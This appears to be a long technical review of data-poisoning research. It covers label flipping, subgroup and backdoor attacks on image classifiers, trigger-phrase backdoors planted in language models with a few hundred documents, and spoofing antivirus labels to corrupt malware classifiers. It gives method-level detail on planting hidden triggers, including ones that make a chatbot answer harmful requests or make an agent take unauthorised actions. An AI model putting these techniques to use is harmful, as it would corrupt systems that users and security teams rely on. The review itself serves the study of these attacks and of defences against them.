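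It is much easier to find a number of label changes that is certainly enough. The researchers add *m* + 1 copies of the target, with the label the attacker wants, to a training set of *m* examples. They train a classifier on the enlarged set, check that it gives the target that label, and list the original examples it misclassifies. Changing the labels of those examples produces a training set that this classifier fits perfectly.

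In a collection of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to allow a boundary that classifies a particular 0 as a 4. The average for that collection was 10.8 of the 1,404 labels. Across 15 data sets, the averages ranged from under 1% of the labels to about 32%. The highest figures overstate how many labels an attacker must change, because they include every example that a flat boundary would have misclassified anyway.

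Changing a handful of labels can sometimes produce the attacker's chosen answer, but the lowest figures understate how many an attacker must change to be confident of success. They show that a boundary with the error the attacker wants exists, but the company's training program may settle on a different one. When the researchers changed the listed labels and retrained, the target received the attacker's answer only 17% of the time for the digits and 33% for census records, where they changed about 3% of the labels. The rate reached 98% for telling pullovers from shirts, but there they changed 13% of the labels.

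For some models the nested problem becomes easy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) studied extremely wide neural networks with a strong penalty on complexity. In these networks, the labels don't affect how much each training picture counts towards an answer. With two classes, the answer is a weighted vote in which each training picture counts as a vote for its own label, weighted by how similarly the network treats that picture and the target. The best attack is to flip the labels with the most weight against the attacker's chosen answer first. Suppose "dog" leads by 10 for the attacker's greyhound, and each greyhound in the training set has a weight of 3. A flip takes 3 from "dog" and adds 3 to "cow", so the lead shrinks by 6 and two flips reverse the answer.

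This lets researchers count the necessary flips exactly. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied theirs to CIFAR-10. For some test pictures, no choice of 1,000 flips (2% of the training labels) could change the network's correct answer. The count is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The researchers also supplied features from a separate model trained without labels, so the attacker could influence only the last stage of learning.

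The problem simplifies in a similar way when the labels record which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that, in the setting it studies, flipping one of these labels shifts the training program's adjustment by a fixed amount, regardless of the model's current weights. The attacker then has to find a set of flips whose shifts add up to the desired total.

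### Lowering accuracy with flips alone

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, returned to indiscriminate attacks. Their attacker is one of several contributors to a model that trains in rounds. In each round the attacker sees the model's weights and can flip a limited number of labels. For each picture the attacker controls, a program calculates how far each wrong label would turn the next adjustment to the weights away from the direction correct labels would give, then flips the labels with the largest effect.

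El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this rule turns the adjustment as far as possible in a single round of logistic regression, although it may not be best over a whole training run. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, flips chosen this way generally did more damage than the same number of random ones. The effect appeared with as few as 5% of labels flipped, and a small neural network was also vulnerable. For a fixed number of flips, the attacker did better when choosing from many pictures than when flipping most of the labels in a small batch, probably because a larger pool contains more damaging candidates.

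Most attackers would have a harder time, because someone who edits a stored dataset once can't watch the model's weights and choose new labels to flip in each round. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who can't see the weights could train a substitute model on the available data and use it to choose which labels to flip, but they expect weaker results.

Lowering overall accuracy can also take many flips. In *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021), a classifier that separates real faces from fake ones lost only 7 percentage points of accuracy when 37.5% of its training labels were flipped. The researchers suspect that the training data contained so many similar pictures that the remaining correct labels were enough. An attacker who can flip only a few labels will usually do more damage by concentrating on a small part of the data.

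### Small groups

*Fragile Giants* (2024) places attacks on a subgroup between indiscriminate attacks and attacks on particular inputs. For example, an attacker might want the model to misidentify all greyhounds, including ones that nobody has photographed yet. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the attacker collects examples from the group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

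Once the attacker has picked the group, further optimisation may add little. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) compares an optimised attack with random flips inside a subgroup. In one test on a support vector machine, the optimised attack reduced subgroup accuracy to 0%, and the same number of random flips reduced it to 2.8%. This is probably because members of a small group resemble one another, so wrong labels on some affect the rest. Random flips became less effective as the group grew, and much less effective when the target was the whole population.

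The damage can also stay mostly within the chosen classes. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) covers training shared among participants who each keep their own data. When attackers relabelled one class as another, the share of the first class that the model recognised usually fell by more than 6%. The effect on classes other than these two was about a tenth as large.

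Overall accuracy barely registers this kind of damage. Suppose a class makes up a share *b* of the test data. Let *A*₁ be the model's accuracy on that class and *A*₂ its accuracy on everything else. Overall accuracy is the weighted average

*A* = *b* *A*₁ + (1 − *b*) *A*₂

If poisoning changes only *A*₁, overall accuracy falls by *b* times the fall in *A*₁. Since *A*₁ can't fall by more than 1,

fall in *A* ≤ *b*

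If 10 of the company's 400 test pictures show greyhounds, *b* is 2.5%. A model that gets every greyhound wrong loses at most 2.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, and less if it already got some wrong. The bound holds for any model and any part of the test data, but it assumes that the attack doesn't lower accuracy on the rest. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose the problem at once.

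### Forty-eight trucks

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at intersections in Melbourne. About 8,100 of the recordings were of cars and only about 260 were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck recordings in the training set as cars. These made up 0.5% of all the recordings, but about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. The resulting network classified 95.7% of the truck recordings in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the relabelling.

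Under the bound, an attack on a rare class could lower overall accuracy by up to 2.7 points here, and a sufficiently large test set would reveal that drop. Dahme therefore goes too far in describing such attacks as provably invisible to anyone monitoring overall accuracy.

The experiment is also weaker evidence than the 95.7% suggests. A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points below the clean network. If the clean network recognised every car, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. Dahme lists its rate of truck-to-car errors as about 0%, but doesn't report how many trucks it identified correctly. If it had identified nearly all of them, misclassifying 95.7% of them after poisoning should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, unless the network improved elsewhere.

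The shortage of trucks may account for much of the error. If cows outnumbered dogs by 31 to 1 in the two-curve example, as cars outnumber trucks here, the ideal learner would call 76% of dogs cows even with every label correct. Relabelling 26% of the dogs would raise the figure only to 86%. Real truck sounds may be easier to tell from car sounds than the dogs are from the cows in this example, so it shows only why the missing baseline matters.

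Dahme used one network design and three training runs per setting. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 39 trucks. Doubling the flips to 96 didn't increase the error rate, and Dahme lists 192 flips for the largest attack, although the training set had only about 182 trucks. The experiment illustrates the bound well, but it is poor evidence for how many flips such an attack needs.

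### Chest X-rays

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test with images. They trained DenseNet121, a standard image network, to detect signs of pneumonia in 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment they chose one group of patients by sex, age or both, and changed some of its "pneumonia" labels to "no finding". They tried seven rates of mislabelling from 0% to 100%, repeated the training on five different splits of the data, and left the test labels unchanged.

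The poisoned networks missed more pneumonia in the chosen group, while their performance on other patients mostly did not drop. Kulkarni and colleagues scored each attack by how quickly performance on the group fell behind overall performance as the share of flipped labels rose. The score was 3.91 for women and 3.59 for men. Among the age groups they reported, it was lowest for patients aged 40 to 60 (0.94) and highest for those under 20 (3.85). An attacker might not need patient records to pick out a group, because other researchers have found that networks can often infer sex and age from X-rays.

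Flipping one group's labels sometimes affected other groups. Flipping labels for patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60. Flipping labels for girls and women under 20 mainly harmed boys and men of the same age, and the score for the intended group was slightly negative. Some groups were too small for reliable results. The scores measure a trend across all seven rates, so they don't show how few flips would do serious harm.

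Kulkarni and colleagues then tested the poisoned networks on two much larger outside collections, with 191,023 and 230,711 usable X-rays. The bias against women appeared in both, with scores of 3.18 and 3.12. The bias against patients under 20 did not appear, because neither collection included children. For this bias, *b* in the bound was close to zero, so a hospital that checked the network on either collection would have had almost no chance of finding it.

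## Wrong labels tied to a hidden trigger, and how many are needed

Measuring accuracy on greyhounds would expose an attack on them, but not a backdoor, which causes errors only when a picture contains the trigger.

Suppose an attacker adds a small white square to the corner of 40 of the company's 1,000 dog pictures and labels those 40 "cow", leaving the other 960 correctly labelled. Two rules now fit the collection well: pictures that look like dogs are dogs, and pictures with a white square are cows. A model that learns both will classify unmarked dogs correctly and call a dog with the square a cow. Test pictures without the square can't reveal the second rule, and any marked dogs in the test set are also labelled "cow", so the test counts the model's error as correct.

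Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated this with American road signs. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to a collection of 8,612 road pictures. Each copied sign had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and was labelled as a speed-limit sign. Depending on the sticker, the trained network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

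Average accuracy on signs without stickers was 90.0% for an unpoisoned network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. But in the network poisoned with the bomb sticker, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. This drop is hard to see in the average but would have shown up in a class-by-class test.

In this experiment, Gu and colleagues imagined a company that pays an outsider to train its network. The outsider is the attacker, and can change the training settings as well as the data. In a separate test on handwritten digits, they sometimes had to change those settings before the network would fit the poisoned data. They presented 10% as a small share of marked images in that test, but later attacks needed far less.

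The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network that started from an unpoisoned model scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

### Changing only the labels

Anyone who looked through the road pictures could have noticed the stickers. An attacker who can only change labels leaves no such evidence, but seems to need a trigger that some pictures already contain, such as a red collar.

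*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that the trigger doesn't have to appear in any training picture. Its attack, FLIP, works because every labelled picture pushes the network's weights in some direction during training. A marked dog labelled "cow" pushes them towards a backdoor, and a combination of unmarked pictures with wrong labels can push them in nearly the same direction. The attacker privately trains a backdoored model on marked pictures and records how its weights change. A program then searches for labels to give the unmarked pictures that would change the weights in a similar way.

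Jha and colleagues tried relabelling the pictures that resemble the trigger, and this worked about as well as relabelling pictures at random. Both methods needed roughly ten times as many labels as FLIP, so FLIP's effect seems to depend on how the chosen flips combine.

On CIFAR-10, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, 150 flipped labels made the network misclassify 12.4% of marked trucks as deer. The rate was 54.9% with 300 flips, 87.2% with 500 and 99.4% with 1,000. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.4% with no flips to 90.7% with 1,000. The attack was less effective with other triggers and networks. A trigger of three altered pixels reached only 29.9% with 1,500 flips, and the wave pattern reached 48.0% on a different network with 1,000.

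The attacker doesn't need to know which network the victim will train. Labels designed for one network gave the attack a 98% success rate on a larger network from the same family. The rate was 40% when the victim trained only the last layer of a large, pretrained vision transformer.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the main result. When 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels (3%) were changed, their network classified 99.7% of marked test trucks as deer, compared with 0.1% after training on correct labels. They used the altered labels that Jha and colleagues released, so this confirms the labels' effect but doesn't independently test the search for them. Dey and Islam ran the search themselves for three other pairs of classes and got success rates between 94.4% and 99.4%. A patch in one corner of the picture worked only 32.4% of the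 time, whereas Jha and colleagues reported 99.9% for patches in all four corners.

Only 3% of the labels were flipped, but the flips were concentrated in one class. When the goal was to make the network classify marked dogs as cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 flips landed on dogs, which is 28% of all the dogs in the training set. Overall accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points. Dogs make up a tenth of the test set, so if they accounted for the whole loss, accuracy on dogs would have fallen by about 32 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on dogs might therefore reveal a problem with their labels, although it wouldn't reveal the trigger.

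### Why a few coordinated errors can beat many random ones

An attacker can do this with 3% of the labels because those labels all push the model towards the same mistake. Random errors largely cancel out, which is why the digit networks described earlier tolerated 100 random labels for every correct one.

As before, the attacker only needs to change which label is more common within a small group. If 40 of the company's 2,000 pictures show dogs in red collars and none of the cows wears one, relabelling 21 of those dogs as cows can make a learner label all 40 as cows. Changing about 1% of the labels then causes errors on 2% of the pictures. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a general version of this argument, in which flipping slightly more than ε/2 of the labels can force an error rate of ε on a learner that picks the best-fitting rule.

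A mark that the attacker adds is easier still, because no correctly labelled picture contains it. To see what this does to the number of pictures needed, give the logistic regression from the first section one extra feature, *m*. It equals 1 if the white square is present and 0 otherwise, and it has its own weight, *v*:

*s* = (total from the animal's features) + *vm*

Suppose the rest of the model is already trained and stays fixed, a typical dog has a total of −3, and *v* starts at zero. The training program goes through the pictures once, one at a time, with a step size of 0.1. After each picture it makes this adjustment:

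change in *v* = 0.1 × (*y* − *p*) × *m*

Here *y* is the label (1 for "cow", 0 for "dog") and *p* is again the model's probability for "cow". For an unmarked picture, *m* is 0, so *v* doesn't change, whatever the label. Each marked dog labelled "cow" raises *v*, by about 0.095 at first and by about 0.05 as *v* approaches 3. After about 40 such pictures, *v* passes 3, *s* becomes positive and the model classifies a typical marked dog as a cow.

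In this simple model, how much the marked pictures raise *v* depends on their number, not their share of the collection. Forty marked pictures raise *v* by the same amount in a collection of 2,000, where they make up 2%, as in a collection of 2 million, where they make up 0.002%.

A stronger mark also reduces the number of pictures needed. If *m* were 2 for marked pictures, each one would move *v* twice as far, and *v* would count double in *s*, so about ten pictures would be enough. If the mark were strong enough, one picture would be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) analyses this case for linear models and a common type of neural network.

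A real network uses the same weights for many purposes rather than keeping one just for the white square, so clean pictures can affect the backdoor too. Only experiments can settle whether the number of poisoned pictures still matters more than their share of the training data.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

The largest experiment on this question used text. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the token that actually comes next serves as the label. A document in which nonsense follows a certain phrase is therefore like a marked picture of a dog labelled "cow".

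*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is by Souly, Rando and colleagues, who worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount.

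The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each one began like an ordinary document, continued with the trigger phrase and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in total.

One hundred documents failed to plant the backdoor, while 250 and 500 documents succeeded at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered the text noticeably degraded if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the effect was about the same.

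"Near-constant" is a fair but loose description, because Souly and colleagues tried only three counts. For each model, the number needed lay somewhere between 100 and 250, and it could have varied within that range.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, but success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a chatbot to answer harmful requests after a trigger, even as the number of clean examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

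Packing many poisoned examples into each training step made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, which would fit the arithmetic for *v*. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the arithmetic doesn't predict this.

The 250-document result concerns text and a behaviour, producing nonsense, that is harmless and simple to learn. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

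Experiments from 2026 suggest that the number varies widely:

- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) fine-tuned a small set of added weights. Ten poisoned examples had no effect and 25 gave a success rate of 100%, in a single run at each setting.
- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model to take an unauthorised action after a trigger. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and the count predicted success better than the share.
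- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a similarly complex behaviour before the model's later training. In a single run, 2,500 documents produced it at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of prompts. Using 200 times as many raised that to 20.0%.

Pallakonda and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, though the study varied the amount of clean data only about fourfold. Hu and colleagues' result shows that 250 documents is not a general estimate of what an attacker needs.

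General damage to a model depends on the share of its training text that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as a result of this corruption. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share, and *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and how long it trains. Adding clean text lowers ε, so it should reduce this kind of damage, but it may do little against a backdoor.

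### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can even strengthen the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found this in language models and in a small image classifier.

Clarke and colleagues took a classifier that could already recognise handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label "7". They also included 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they then put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7".

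They repeated the fine-tuning with an extra 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. The poisoned share fell from 20% to about 4%, but the classifier now labelled 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. It made that mistake on at most 0.3% of pictures without the patch. Adding 9,000 more clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the error rate on patched pictures to 6.2%, so the effect depended on which digits the clean pictures showed. Every run had the same number of training steps, and the figures are averages over 20 runs.

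The extra pictures changed how far the backdoor spread, but the model nearly always classified marked digits from 0 to 4 as sevens, with or without those pictures.

Suppose every greyhound photo in the training set has a white square and the label "cow". The model could learn that the square means "cow", that greyhounds are cows, or some mixture of the two. If someone adds greyhound photos without the square and labels them "dog", only the square still predicts the label "cow". The model then relies more on the square and becomes more likely to classify a retriever with the square as a cow.

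Clarke and colleagues describe this with a formula for the strength of the learned backdoor, *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

*n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c the number of clean ones. *q* is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger and the wrong behaviour, and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the wrong behaviour to the ordinary features and to the trigger, respectively. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500.

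With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. A language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples gave a similar result. The poisoned examples were lists of numbers from a model told to answer in German, and each request for a list mentioned the name Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned another name.

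When *n*_c is very large, the last term almost vanishes and *L* depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned examples, *L* can't exceed 0.25, however much clean data there is. This may help explain the 250-document result, because Souly and colleagues' models always had a very large amount of ordinary text without the trigger. But Clarke and colleagues designed the formula for fine-tuning, and it doesn't cover everything they saw there. For example, one model learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

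Apart from the digit classifier, these experiments used two small language models. Even so, the results give the company a reason not to judge a doubtful batch of pictures by training on that batch alone. The batch could look harmless in that test but create a backdoor once the company mixes it with its own clean pictures.

### Share of the data, share of the class, and count

The table compares some of these attacks with the truck recordings from the previous section, which involved no trigger.

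| Attack | Share of all training data | Share of the attacked class | Absolute count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck sounds labelled "car" | 0.5% | 26% | 48 recordings | 95.7% of trucks called cars |
| Label-only backdoor, dogs to cats | 3% | 28% | 1,500 labels | 94.7% of marked dogs called cats |
| Marked digits, few clean ones | 20% | 100% of digits 0 to 4 | 500 pictures | 9.8% of other marked digits called sevens |
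| Marked digits, many clean ones | 4% | 5% of digits 0 to 4 | 500 pictures | 60.5% of other marked digits called sevens |
| Nonsense after a phrase, smallest model | 0.0035% | no classes | 250 documents | backdoor worked |
| Nonsense after a phrase, largest model | 0.00016% | no classes | 250 documents | backdoor worked |

The percentages in the first column are shares of tokens for text and shares of labelled examples for pictures, so the almost 20,000-fold difference between them doesn't mean that language models are that much easier to poison than image classifiers. A flipped label changes one answer, while a poisoned document contains about 1,680 tokens on average, most of them chosen by the attacker. Dey and Islam's network also trained on each of its 1,500 wrong labels 200 times, which makes 300,000 times in total, while the language models trained on each poisoned document once.

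The count shows how much material an attacker has to plant, and the share of the class shows how many correct labels counteract the wrong ones. The share of all data determines how likely a random check is to find anything. Someone who checked 1,000 random CIFAR-10 labels after the label-only attack would find about 30 wrong ones. For the largest language model, if ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, a reader would find one poisoned document in about every 600,000, on average.

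## Harmless files labelled as malware

Malware classifiers usually get their training labels from antivirus programs, and an outsider can influence those labels without access to the training data. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Under Siege*, call this label spoofing. Their attacker alters a harmless app so that antivirus programs mistake it for malware, then waits for someone to train a classifier on the mislabelled app.

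### Labels from antivirus programs

Malware collections are too large for specialists to label by hand. *EMBER2024* (2025), for example, has more than 3.2 million labelled files. Researchers therefore use services such as VirusTotal, which accepts files from anyone, scans each one with more than 70 commercial antivirus engines and reports which ones flagged it.

VirusTotal itself doesn't label files as malicious or harmless, as *Maat* (2020) points out. The people who build a training set do that, usually by counting. If *V*(*x*) is the number of engines that flag file *x*, they choose a threshold *t* and apply a simple rule:

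label *x* "malicious" if *V*(*x*) ≥ *t*

Researchers disagree widely about *t*, the number of engines that must flag a file before it is labelled malicious. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common choice is about 10. *EMBERSim* (2023) reports that more than 40 engines had flagged each malicious file in the original EMBER collection. VirusTotal's set of engines also changes, so a file can reach a fixed threshold one year and fall below it the next. *Maat* concludes that fixed thresholds are unsustainable, but *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) finds that simple thresholds can still give accurate labels despite these changes.

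Ten detections are also weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that antivirus companies receive one another's results and use them to improve their systems. One company's false detection can therefore spread to others, as happened in an experiment described in a later section.

### How an outsider gets a wrong label

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) noted that attackers can submit files to these services, but assumed they can't control the labels, so it studied only clean-label poisoning. Lan and colleagues showed that this assumption overestimated the security of the labelling system, because an attacker who can't control the engines can still predict how they will respond.

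Antivirus engines and classifiers examine a file differently. Engines rely heavily on signatures, which are fragments or fingerprints of known malware, and one match can be enough for a detection even if the file does nothing harmful. A classifier sees only the file's features, which may leave out parts of it. Writing φ(*x*) for those features, the attacker needs an altered file *x*′ for which

φ(*x*′) ≈ φ(*x*), but *V*(*x*) < *t* ≤ *V*(*x*′)

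To the training program, *x*′ is then the original harmless file with its label flipped.

In the dog-and-cow example, suppose the company has 70 people check each picture for small details they have seen only in pictures of cows, and records "cow" if ten of them find one. The company's model uses only the middle of the picture. Someone can then get a dog picture labelled "cow" by adding such a detail to the margin, while the middle still shows an ordinary dog.

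VirusTotal shows its results to whoever submitted the file, so the attacker can check that the label is wrong before anyone trains on it. Whether the file gets into a particular company's training set is less certain, because that depends on which files the company downloads.

### Forty thousand Android apps

Lan and colleagues took 20,769 harmless apps from the Google Play store and altered them so that antivirus engines would find something associated with malware, without changing what the apps did. When they uploaded 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal, engines flagged all of them. An average of 13 of the 62 engines available at the time flagged each app, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 20.

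The alteration required unpacking and rebuilding each app, which might have caused the detections by itself. To rule this out, Lan and colleagues also submitted 20,284 apps that they had rebuilt without the alteration, and no engine flagged any of them.

An app with 13 detections is labelled malicious at a threshold of 10, but not at 20 or 40. The attack's success therefore depends on which threshold the builder of the training set chooses, and the attacker may not know it.

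To avoid contaminating public data, Lan and colleagues had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack. They randomly split about 40,000 apps, half harmless and half malicious, into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated the split ten times. In each training set they relabelled some of the harmless apps as malware. The experiment measures the effect of such labels once they are in a training set, but not how often they would get there.

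Lan and colleagues extracted features from the apps with three methods. Drebin records which permissions an app requests, which system functions it calls and which network addresses it contains. MaMaDroid calculates how often one type of system call follows another. MalScan maps which functions call which others and measures how central each function is in that network. None of the three uses the part of the app that the researchers altered, so a spoofed app has the same features as the original.

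A malware classifier gives each app a score, and its operator chooses the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. Operators need a low false-alarm rate because most apps are harmless. In a store with a million harmless apps, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% means 1,000. The table shows the share of malware each classifier detected when Lan and colleagues set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

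| Features and classifier | No poison | 1% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 56.2% |

Lan and colleagues' detailed results show smaller losses from 1% poison than their summary, which reports a 15% loss of detection performance at low false-alarm rates. The neural network lost 11.6 percentage points, and the other four classifiers lost between 1.3 and 3.6. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, no classifier lost more than 2 points.

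Even these figures are uncertain, because each test set had only about 4,150 harmless apps. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore allowed about four false alarms, and the scores of a few unusual apps could change the result a lot. The neural network's detection rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across the ten splits. The damage from 20% poison is much too large to be chance, but an attacker would have to get about 6,600 spoofed apps into the training set, making up some 40% of all the harmless apps there.

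These wrong labels reduce detection because they all make the same error, marking harmless apps as malware. A classifier trained on them tends to give harmless apps higher scores. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, the operator must raise the score needed for an alarm, and more malware falls below it. If the operator instead keeps detection at 95% of malware, false alarms increase. For the support vector machine, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.7% to 2.2% with 1% poison and to 12.0% with 20%.

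The models that combine many decision trees were the least affected, as a random forest was in Khan and Abusager's experiment with mislabelled digits. With 20% poison, the models that combine trees lost 12 to 19 points, compared with 37 for the support vector machine and 47 for the neural network.

### A false alarm for one app

Lan and colleagues also tried to make the classifiers flag one harmless app, TikTok. They added slightly different copies of its features to the training set, all labelled as malware. Five copies made up 0.015% of the training data.

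At a false-alarm rate of 1%, five copies made four of the five classifiers flag the real TikTok every time, and the neural network flag it 80% of the time. At 0.1%, five copies made MaMaDroid flag it 90% of the time, MalScan 80% and the neural network 60%, but the boosted trees and the support vector machine never did. The boosted trees flagged it every time with 500 copies, while the support vector machine never did, even with 1,000. At the 1% rate, the classifiers detected other malware about as well as before, so an ordinary test would probably miss the attack.

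This is a strong result for so few copies, but it comes from one app. Lan and colleagues also made the copies by editing lists of features, and did not build the corresponding apps or check how antivirus engines would label them.

They tested one defence, Deep k-NN, which compares each training example with its nearest neighbours and looks for labels that don't match. It largely failed against 100 copies of TikTok. The copies were so similar that each one's neighbours were mostly other copies with the same wrong label. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time with every classifier.

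At 0.1% the defence sometimes worked, but it made the classifier miss far more real malware. With MalScan it stopped the false alarm for TikTok but cut detection of real malware from 62.6% to 15.2%, so a company would be better off with the poisoned classifier. Even when there was no poison to remove, the defence cut detection from 66.8% to 18.5%.

The company could check for this attack more cheaply before training. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so copies of a well-known app with the wrong signature deserve suspicion. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could use lists of original signatures to protect some legitimate apps. They also recommend that classifiers use more of each file, which would make it harder to hide an alteration from them. (General methods for finding wrong labels come later.)

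### Ransomware variants on a sharing platform

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a real incident from 2020 called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples of it to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, the recorded moment when a program is built. The researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one original file into many variants.

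Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as that ransomware. These labels were questionable rather than plainly wrong, because a broken copy can't lock anyone's files but still contains much of the ransomware's code.

MITRE ATLAS says the variants "poisoned the dataset" that models use to identify this family. It names no affected model, reports no measured change in accuracy and lists no references. The uploader and the motive are unknown. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database, repeats McAfee's account almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation.

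The incident shows that an outsider could put large numbers of manipulated files on a platform that supplies training data, and that antivirus companies would label them as malware. It doesn't show that any classifier got worse. Training on many near-copies might have given this ransomware family too much weight, or taught a model to flag harmless programs that shared some of the family's code. It might also have made the model better at recognising the ransomware.

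### Blocking harmless software and letting malware through

A classifier that has learned to flag a harmless program hurts the program's developer and users, who will probably complain, so the error is likely to be noticed. If the classifier has learned to treat a malicious program as safe, the victims may not know anything is wrong until the program has done its damage.

Missing malware is the more dangerous error, but a threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get malware labelled as harmless. Suppose a file is labelled as malware when at least *t* = 10 engines flag it. The attacker has to make 10 engines flag a harmless file that none of them flagged before, but has to stop 43 engines from flagging malware that 52 currently flag.

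Yang and colleagues tested whether small changes to Windows programs could make harmless files look malicious and malicious files look harmless. They altered 30 files of each kind and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of antivirus engines that flagged a harmless file rose from 0 to 25.9, well above a threshold of 10. For the malicious files, the average fell only from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still too high for a harmless label, because training sets normally count a file as harmless only if few or no engines flag it.

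A builder could use two thresholds, for example labelling files "malicious" above 40 detections and "harmless" at zero, and leave out everything in between. On these averages, that would exclude both groups of altered files. It would also exclude malware that only a few engines recognise, which is probably the malware a classifier most needs to learn about.

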